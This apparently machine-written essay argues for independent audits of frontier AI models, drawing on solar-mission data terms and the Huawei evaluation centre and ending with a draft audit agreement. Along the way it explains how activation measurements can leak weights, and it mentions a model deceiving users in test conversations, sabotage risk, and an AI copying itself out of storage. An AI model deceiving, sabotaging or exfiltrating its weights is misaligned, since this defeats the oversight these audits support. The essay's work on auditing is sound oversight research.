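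The arrangement still depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer. Secrets can also leak through a processor's timing or power use, though Tlaie and Farrell expect such attacks only from the most capable adversaries, such as states. Whoever houses the server is best placed to take these measurements, so the evaluator's tests are at greater risk if the developer houses it, and the model's weights are at greater risk if the evaluator does.

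Changing the program is also awkward. An evaluator often thinks of a new test only after seeing the results of the last one. Both sides must review each new version unless they have agreed on a program that can run many kinds of test, and such a program is harder to check for leaks.

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered protected hardware the most promising way to keep weights and tests private, but wrote that nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, calls the underlying confidential computing "production-ready". But the part that evaluators would use to examine a model is still only a design, and the proposal recommends a pilot facility to test it. No one seems to have published a trial in which an outside evaluator used such a system to inspect the internals of a closed frontier model.

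Homomorphic encryption might one day replace the protected chip. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so an evaluator could test a model she cannot read. Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models. Another technique, differential privacy, hides details by adding random noise to the results. This helps protect individual users, but it could also hide a small effect that the evaluator is trying to measure.

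### Measurements without the weights

The 2026 proposal for "de facto glass-box" evaluation combines confidential computing with an interface that returns measurements of the model's internals but never the raw weights. The evaluator might request a probe's score, or steer the model and read its answer. Further controls restrict what may leave the system, to limit how much anyone could reconstruct.

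Those further controls are necessary because measurements can reveal weights. The calculation at the beginning of this comparison multiplies one number by 0.5 and another by −1, then adds the products. An evaluator who doesn't know the weights can enter 1 and 0 and get 0.5, then enter 0 and 1 and get −1. She now knows both weights, although the interface never displayed either.

In a real model, steering lets an evaluator choose some of a layer's inputs, so a similar trick could work on a larger scale. A block of calculations with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, which at one byte each would take up a tenth of the daily gigabyte. The outflow limit would still protect the terabyte as a whole, but not every part of it.

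Hurel and colleagues cite a similar attack from 2024, in which Nicholas Carlini and others recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. The attack used the limited information about word probabilities that OpenAI then offered to ordinary customers. An interface for evaluators could round its readings, restrict how many it gives, or refuse suspicious combinations of requests. But each restriction would also make some legitimate tests impossible, and the evaluator might not be able to tell whether a refusal was protecting a secret or hiding a problem.

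Interfaces for reading and changing activations already exist for models with published weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, offers one. Its service shows that these tools work on large models, but not that they can keep weights secret, because anyone can already download the weights of those models.

The evaluator must also be able to trust what the interface returns. A developer could connect the interface to a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking the model's digital fingerprint before each evaluation, which would reveal any change to the model file since the fingerprint was recorded. This would not prove that the developer's customers were using the same file. To confirm that, the evaluator would need a way to check the fingerprints of the models serving customers.

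### The centre that examined Huawei's code

British inspectors faced the same difficulty with the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to examine its products for security flaws. British phone companies were buying Huawei's equipment, and the government feared that China might use it to spy or to cut off communications.

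Huawei paid for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre and employed its staff, who held high-level security clearances and could read source code that Huawei kept secret from customers and competitors. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised the arrangement in 2013 because Huawei's employees were in effect checking Huawei. The government kept the centre but gave the intelligence agency GCHQ a leading part in choosing senior staff.

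It also set up an oversight board in 2014. The head of the government's cybersecurity agency chaired it, a Huawei executive was his deputy, and other members came from government and the phone companies. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. The board published an annual report that left out technical details that would help an attacker.

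The board's reports criticized Huawei, even though the company was paying for the reviews. In 2018 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance about the risks from Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software development and found no material progress on the previous year's problems. One product contained 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, so an engineer who fixed a flaw in one copy might easily miss the others. The government's experts attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

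The inspectors also had trouble proving that they were reading the right code. Phone companies install a finished program, which a computer produces from the source code. If the centre can't produce an identical program from the source code it has read, it can't be sure that the installed version contains nothing else. Huawei's way of building software was so inconsistent that the centre struggled to do this for years. This check is easier for an AI evaluator, because a copy of the weights either matches or does not. But the inspectors could read Huawei's source code, while an evaluator who has a model's weights has only a very long list of numbers.

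Huawei's funding evidently did not stop the centre from criticising the company in public. Huawei needed the government's approval to keep selling in Britain, the government had a say in who ran the centre, and the board's chairman did not work for Huawei. An evaluation centre funded by an AI developer without any of these conditions would be quite different from this one.

The centre had no power to make Huawei repair its engineering, and the government eventually excluded the company from British 5G networks because of American sanctions rather than the centre's findings. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from some of its usual chip suppliers, and the government's experts no longer believed they could vouch for products built with replacement chips. In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered phone companies to remove what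 they had by the end of 2027.

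## Carrying the mission terms over to AI audits

Britain could insist on inspecting Huawei's code because Huawei wanted to sell to British phone companies, and ESA could set terms for instrument teams because it had a spacecraft to offer them. Anyone who wants to apply ESA's terms to AI first has to decide whether a model corresponds to the Sun, which scientists study; an instrument, which its builders own; or the data, which the builders eventually release.

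The mission documents don't discuss AI. The argument for applying their terms to AI audits is new and no specialist has tested it, so it deserves more suspicion than the documents themselves.

### The Sun, the instrument or the data

An evaluator might find that a model breaks rules more often when nothing indicates that it is being tested. How she may use this finding depends on which comparison she accepts.

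In an AI audit, the model corresponds to the Sun, the outside auditor to the principal investigator (PI), her tests to the instrument, and the developer to the space agency that carries the instrument to a good vantage point. Under the mission terms, the auditor would have a few months alone with her measurements to check them, then have to publish them in enough detail for others to find her mistakes. The developer would have no say in the result. These terms would protect the auditor's independence and also give her a deadline, which most discussions of audits leave out. The analogy is limited because the Sun has no owner or trade secrets, and it will still be there when somebody wants to repeat the measurement.

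If the model is like an instrument, the developer is the PI and the evaluator is in the position of ESA's engineers. Before the release, the developer has to show the evaluator that the model meets a standard they agreed on in writing, and the evaluator can delay the release if it doesn't. The developer never has to hand over the weights, just as instrument teams never had to give away their detectors. However, ESA's engineers reported to the project rather than to the public, so an evaluator in their position could get the model's rule-breaking fixed without any customer hearing about it.

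If the mission terms applied to an AI model as they do to solar data, the developer would have exclusive use of it for a fixed period and then put the weights in a public archive. An outside evaluator might learn nothing about the model until the release. She could then examine the weights without asking permission, but a criminal could also download them and remove the safeguards.

The weights are the part of an AI model most like an instrument, because the developer owns them, is responsible for what they do and can let others examine them without giving them away. The evaluator's findings are more like data, and they belong to the evaluator rather than the developer. Good terms for AI audits would therefore combine a right of inspection with a deadline for publication. NASA and ESA kept these terms separate in their routine work. They came closest to combining them in the SOHO inquiry,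 when a board with full access to the records published its report on a fixed date.

### Four premises

The argument for borrowing the mission terms rests on four premises:

1. The terms opened the data without ending the incentive to build instruments.
2. AI developers have similar enough incentives.
3. The terms do not depend on public funding, or on data that are harmless to copy.
4. Evaluators and developers can manage the differences in security.

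If all of them hold, similar terms could open frontier models to outsiders without discouraging companies from building them.

The missions support the first premise fairly well. Solar Orbiter filled all ten places on board under a three-month rule, and the teams have released most of their data, though sometimes late. In 1998 the National Research Council recommended that NASA and the European agencies make free exchange of data a condition of working together, though it accepted a head start for principal investigators. It also told the agencies to reserve money for managing and distributing the data. But there is no comparison group, because nobody flew the same mission under stricter or looser terms. The teams also shared only their readings, and nobody knows how many would have applied if ESA had required them to publish their designs too.

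The second premise is only partly true. A scientist who publishes first keeps the credit, and every later paper that uses her data adds to it, whereas a developer wants income and loses some of it when a rival copies its work.

A company that opens an old model after a year may reveal training methods it still uses in its new one, so a competitor could learn about both from the same disclosure. Without that overlap, the company would apparently lose little if it replaces its product every two months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and, according to its *Model deprecations*, will not retire it before 5 February 2027. If Anthropic also set the earliest retirement dates of the next four Opus models one year after release, those models came out on 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, with gaps of 42 to 70 days between releases.

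Developers do sometimes gain from being examined. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and testers who try to break into their systems. Charnock and colleagues add that AI companies often volunteer for assessments, so the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak because companies volunteer for the assessments they expect to benefit from, which tells us little about the ones they refuse.

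The third premise is the weakest, and the best evidence against it comes from the space agencies' own experience. The National Research Council, which looked at astronomy, solar physics and Earth science, found that NASA and ESA did not exchange Earth science data freely, and that this made significant cooperation "difficult, if not almost impossible". It listed commercial interests among the obstacles to sharing, noting that start-up companies hoped to profit from detailed images of the Earth. The Council did not claim that money was the only reason. Still, the two agencies shared solar measurements, which had no commercial value, but struggled to share Earth measurements that could be sold. In this respect, AI models are much closer to the Earth data.

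Governments also paid for the rocket and the spacecraft, and usually for the instruments, so they could demand something for the public in return. A private developer's investors have not attached that condition to their money.

The fourth premise holds for some kinds of access. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk and recommend ordinary remedies for several, such as expiring accounts. Charnock and colleagues suggest splitting sensitive tasks between people so that no single evaluator sees everything. These measures help as long as the model stays on the developer's computers, but they are useless once the weights are public.

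So the argument fails for weights and training methods. It still supports a narrower arrangement in which the developer keeps both, evaluators inspect the model on the developer's computers, and the findings are published by a deadline. This version also needs the premise that somebody can make a developer accept the terms, because no public agency is funding the model the way NASA and ESA fund their missions.

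### Three objections

A developer is under examination in a way that a PI is not. ESA and its instrument teams both wanted good measurements, and a team that made a mistake risked some embarrassment. A developer that fails an audit may lose sales or have to delay a product, so it has a motive to influence the audit.

This rules out the mission terms that relied on goodwill. A developer should not help choose the judges, refuse work because its staff have already done something similar, or decide what goes into the archive. SOHO's PIs could do some or all of these. Terms such as a fixed date or a right to see the original records work even with an unwilling partner.

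Evaluators can already publish harsh conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI doing research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey with too few people and badly framed questions. Anthropic deserves credit for inviting a critic, but another company could have invited a gentler one.

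The objection about power is harder to answer, because ESA controls launches and years of operations, while an evaluator controls nothing that a developer needs. Under purely voluntary terms, the developers with the most to hide can decline. No wording can fix this, so the power has to come from a law that requires audits, or from customers such as banks and governments that refuse to buy unaudited models.

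The terms may still be worth writing before such a law exists. Brundage and colleagues argue that early habits of access and disclosure can influence later formal requirements. A legislator is more likely to copy an agreement that has worked somewhere than to invent one. Until a law is passed, an evaluator who proposes strict terms depends on the developer's willingness to accept them.

Finally, a commercial secret does not lose its value on a fixed date. Exclusive access to a solar measurement matters less once the team has published its main papers, but a good training method stays valuable until competitors discover it or something better replaces it, which might take two months or five years. A developer that releases the method too early can't make it secret again.

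The release deadline should apply to the findings, and secrets should be treated separately. An evaluator can report that a model deceived its users in 3 percent of test conversations without explaining how the developer trained it. If a finding makes no sense without a secret, the developer could remove the passage, but every year it would have to show that it still uses the method and that nobody else has published it. This would be slower than automatic release, and the people judging the developer's case would need to understand the method. But it would be better than the present arrangement, in which Anthropic has given no date for releasing what it removed from METR's report.

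### A draft agreement

Terms that take these objections seriously might look like this:

1. The developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. Evaluators can read and change activations, and fine-tune a separate copy, through accounts that expire when the work ends.
2. A committee that the developer does not appoint issues an open call and chooses the evaluators. Its members may not work for any developer or applicant, and may not have done so in the past two years.
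3. The developer may comment on every proposal but may object on only three grounds: a specific security risk that extra precautions would not remove, an evaluator's conflict of interest, or a demand for more computing time or staff help than the agreement provides. The committee decides.
4. Evaluators get 1 percent of the computing power that the developer uses to run the model, and the developer can't take it back when demand from customers rises.
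5. The evaluators deliver a draft report within six weeks of getting access. The developer then has 90 days to correct factual errors and repair faults. If a fault puts people in immediate danger, the evaluators also inform the committee and a government institute at once.
6. After 90 days the evaluators publish, whether or not the developer has repaired anything. They decide on the wording. The developer may add a reply and remove secrets, but every gap carries a reason and a date for review, and the committee gets the full text.

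The committee resembles the one that judged SOHO's guest proposals, except that the PIs had influence over the membership of SOHO's. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. A government could appoint the committee, but governments buy AI and may want their own country's companies to win. Insurers and large customers would have a direct interest in accurate findings but less interest in dangers to other people, so a mixture of appointers is probably best.

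The draft leaves out the SOHO principal investigators' right to object to duplication, because repeating the developer's own safety tests is one of the most useful things an evaluator can do.

With a computing share of 1 percent, a developer that runs a model on 5,000 chips would have to reserve 50 for evaluators. Over 90 days, that is 50 × 24 × 90 = 108,000 chip-hours, which would be ample for training a probe but perhaps not for rebuilding a tool that translates activations into words. The 1 percent is a guess, and no published audit agreement seems to contain a comparable figure. The agreement would also need a minimum for models that a company uses only internally, because 1 percent of a small number of chips might not be enough to run the model.

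SOHO's planners argued over a much larger share, 30 percent of observing time. They could not add more time for guests, but a developer can rent more chips. Staff who can help the evaluators are likely to be scarcer than chips, so the draft lets a developer object to a proposal that would take too much staff time.

Ninety days is close to Solar Orbiter's three months, and it also has a precedent in computing. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the company 90 days to fix a flaw. ESA's teams use their three months to correct their own measurements, while a software company uses its 90 days to repair a product that someone else has examined. An audit involves both correction and repair. Two weeks should be enough to point out a factual error, but retraining a model to remove a fault could take most of the 90 days, or longer.

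The developer and the auditor should sign the audit terms early, as ESA and its instrument teams did. If the developer agrees to the terms before training the model, it can't adjust them to suit the results.

The National Research Council proposed a similar series of standard agreements for joint missions, which would become more binding as a project advanced. The agencies would begin with a letter of mutual interest and end with a full memorandum of understanding, and each document could state how likely the next stage was. An AI developer could likewise send a letter when it plans a training run, settle the tools and computing share during training, and sign the full agreement before the first internal use.

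The Council found that partners could understand even the most careful MOUs differently, especially when money was short or politics had changed. The draft therefore specifies that the 90 days start when the report is delivered, whereas the solar agreements sometimes left the starting event unclear.

### Testing the deadline on Claude Opus 4.6

We can check whether 90 days is sensible against the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on 5 February 2026. If evaluators had received access that day, tested the model for 20 working days, the minimum that the EU's code generally recommends, and spent two weeks writing, they would have delivered their draft on 18 March, 41 days after the release.

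The table gives the publication date under two deadlines. It also includes a clock that starts at release, because a developer might prefer one. The dates for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 assume, as before, that Anthropic's earliest retirement date for each model is one year after its release.

| What starts the clock | Publication after 90 days | Publication after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model, 5 February 2026 | 6 May 2026, almost three weeks after Opus 4.7 came out | 5 February 2027, the first day on which Anthropic may retire Opus 4.6 |
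| Delivery of the draft, 18 March 2026 | 16 June 2026, almost three weeks after Opus 4.8 came out | 18 March 2027, when Opus 4.6 may have been offline for almost six weeks |

A one-year deadline for releasing audit findings would be nearly useless. The public would learn about a fault just as the company withdrew the model, and nobody outside it could then check the finding. One year worked for SOHO partly because researchers could still observe the Sun and use the data afterwards.

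A ninety-day wait is tolerable. Under either timetable, Anthropic would have replaced Opus 4.6 as its newest Opus model before the findings appeared, but the older model would still have been available. Anthropic still listed it as active on 3 December 2026, so a report published on 16 June would have reached customers more than seven months before the earliest retirement date. Evaluators could also have used the report to decide what to look for in Opus 4.8.

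The result is similar for another model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model's release date as 9 June 2026, so 90 days from the release would have ended on 7 September. The model's successor, Fable 5.1, probably came out six days earlier, on 1 September.

Starting the 90-day clock when the evaluator delivers her report protects the developer's time for repairs, provided that evaluators also have a deadline. Starting it at the release looks simpler, but an evaluator who delivered her report on day 89 would leave the developer one day to respond. Even if the clock starts at delivery, customers are exposed to the model's faults while they wait for repairs. The best solution is to give evaluators access several weeks before the release, so that the developer can repair the worst faults before anyone buys the model.

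The actual outside review of Opus 4.6 was published sooner than any date in the table. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work or the company's, along with other material. METR reviewed versions dated 11 February and 3 March and published its review on 12 March, 35 days after the model's release. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misbehaviour was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting arguments weak.

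METR was mainly reviewing Anthropic's reasoning, which takes less time than a month of white-box tests. Even so, the speed suggests 90 days should be a maximum. If a developer has no corrections and nothing to repair, the evaluators should be free to publish the next day.

METR (2026) also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An evaluator who finishes before release can give an early warning but lacks this evidence, so the agreement might add a short second review after a few months of public use.

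Audit reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. The report on Opus 4.6 should identify the exact version tested, and Anthropic's reply should state whether each fault is still present in Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Otherwise a reader in June would learn nothing about the two models that had followed Opus 4.6.

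### What an audit archive could hold

Reports are the easiest thing to archive because they are small and, with the secrets removed, about as harmless to copy as an image of the corona. An archive should keep every version, since a developer's corrections may be interesting too. METR did something like this with Opus 4.6 by publishing its reviews of both versions of Anthropic's report.

Test results are more useful to a sceptic and more awkward to release. A report might state that a model deceived its users in 3 percent of conversations. To check that figure, another researcher needs the conversations, the grading instructions and the program that applied them. This is equivalent to having the raw solar readings and the calibration software as well as the finished measurements.

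But the conversations may contain instructions for a cyberattack, and they reveal the test questions. The archive could give the whole set to other approved evaluators immediately and open the harmless part to everyone once a new test replaces the old one. Some of the most dangerous material might have to stay closed permanently.

Somebody has to keep the model if anyone is to ask it something new, because reports and old conversations don't allow that. Similarly, in the dispute over the Sun's core, the two re-analyses of 2019 would have been impossible if the data had vanished a year after the 2017 claim.

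Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, one year after the date in its version number. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, so outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's own platforms to repeat or extend the brief tests done before that model's release. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need "for ongoing and comparative studies". Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to replaced models important for this reason.

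Anthropic has at least promised to keep evidence that an audit could use. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, dated 4 November 2025, commits it to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant use inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also keep a report on each retired model, including an interview in which staff ask the model about its development and its preferences for later models.

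This commitment preserves the models without granting a right of access, as if ESA had promised to keep SOHO's data but not to share it. It lasts only as long as the company does, and the company can change it. It also may not cover the versions that evaluators would most like to see. Anthropic ran some of its most informative experiments on early versions of its models, and the commitment could exclude a version that misbehaved in training and never had significant use.

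Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. That is a fair reason not to serve every old model to millions of customers at all hours, but a much weaker reason to refuse an evaluator who needs one old model for two weeks. The company could store the weights cheaply and load them only when the committee has approved a study.

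Anthropic has shown that keeping a retired model available is feasible. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service, and to others who apply for API access. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company intends to approve these applications liberally. It chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of it, and it makes no similar promise for the others. An archive for audits should instead give priority to models that are the subject of disputed claims. It should also give auditors access to the models' internals, which they cannot examine through a chat service.

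Elon Musk's company xAI has gone further and published the weights of older models, as the comparison with solar data would suggest. It released Grok-1 in March 2024 under a licence that allows almost any use. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) describes a model with 314 billion weights in a 318-gigabyte download, which needed very expensive hardware to run. Willison found very little information about the training data. The released version had not been fine-tuned for any particular task, so an evaluator could examine its internals freely but could not learn from it how a finished chatbot responds to users.

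Grok 2 followed under tighter conditions. Research and non-commercial use are free, but the licence forbids anyone to use the model to train other large AI models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Evidently xAI thought its old model could still help a competitor. This supports the objection that commercial secrets don't lose their value by a set date, though xAI accepted some of the risk by releasing the model. Outsiders do want old models, since xAI's page for the weights has recorded 7,813 downloads in one month.

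Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* reports that the six months ended in February 2026 with nothing released, and it still counted the promise as broken that summer. Solar Orbiter's teams have also missed deadlines, but unlike Musk, who had only made an announcement, they had agreed to theirs in advance with an agency that could ask questions.

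Even storing a dangerous model may be a mistake. *On model weight preservation* considers a case where Anthropic has to shut down a model quickly because it turns out to be able to help build biological weapons or improve itself. If the company keeps the weights, a thief might steal them, or the AI might copy itself out. The essay argues that in a severe enough case, Anthropic should break its promise and delete the weights.

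That is right for the extreme case, but a developer could also use it as an excuse to delete a model that had merely embarrassed the company. Deletion should therefore need the outside committee's agreement, unless there is no time to ask. Instead of deleting a model, a developer could encrypt it, as OpenAI says it did with the model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The developer could also split the key between itself, the committee and a government institute, so that none of them could open the file alone.
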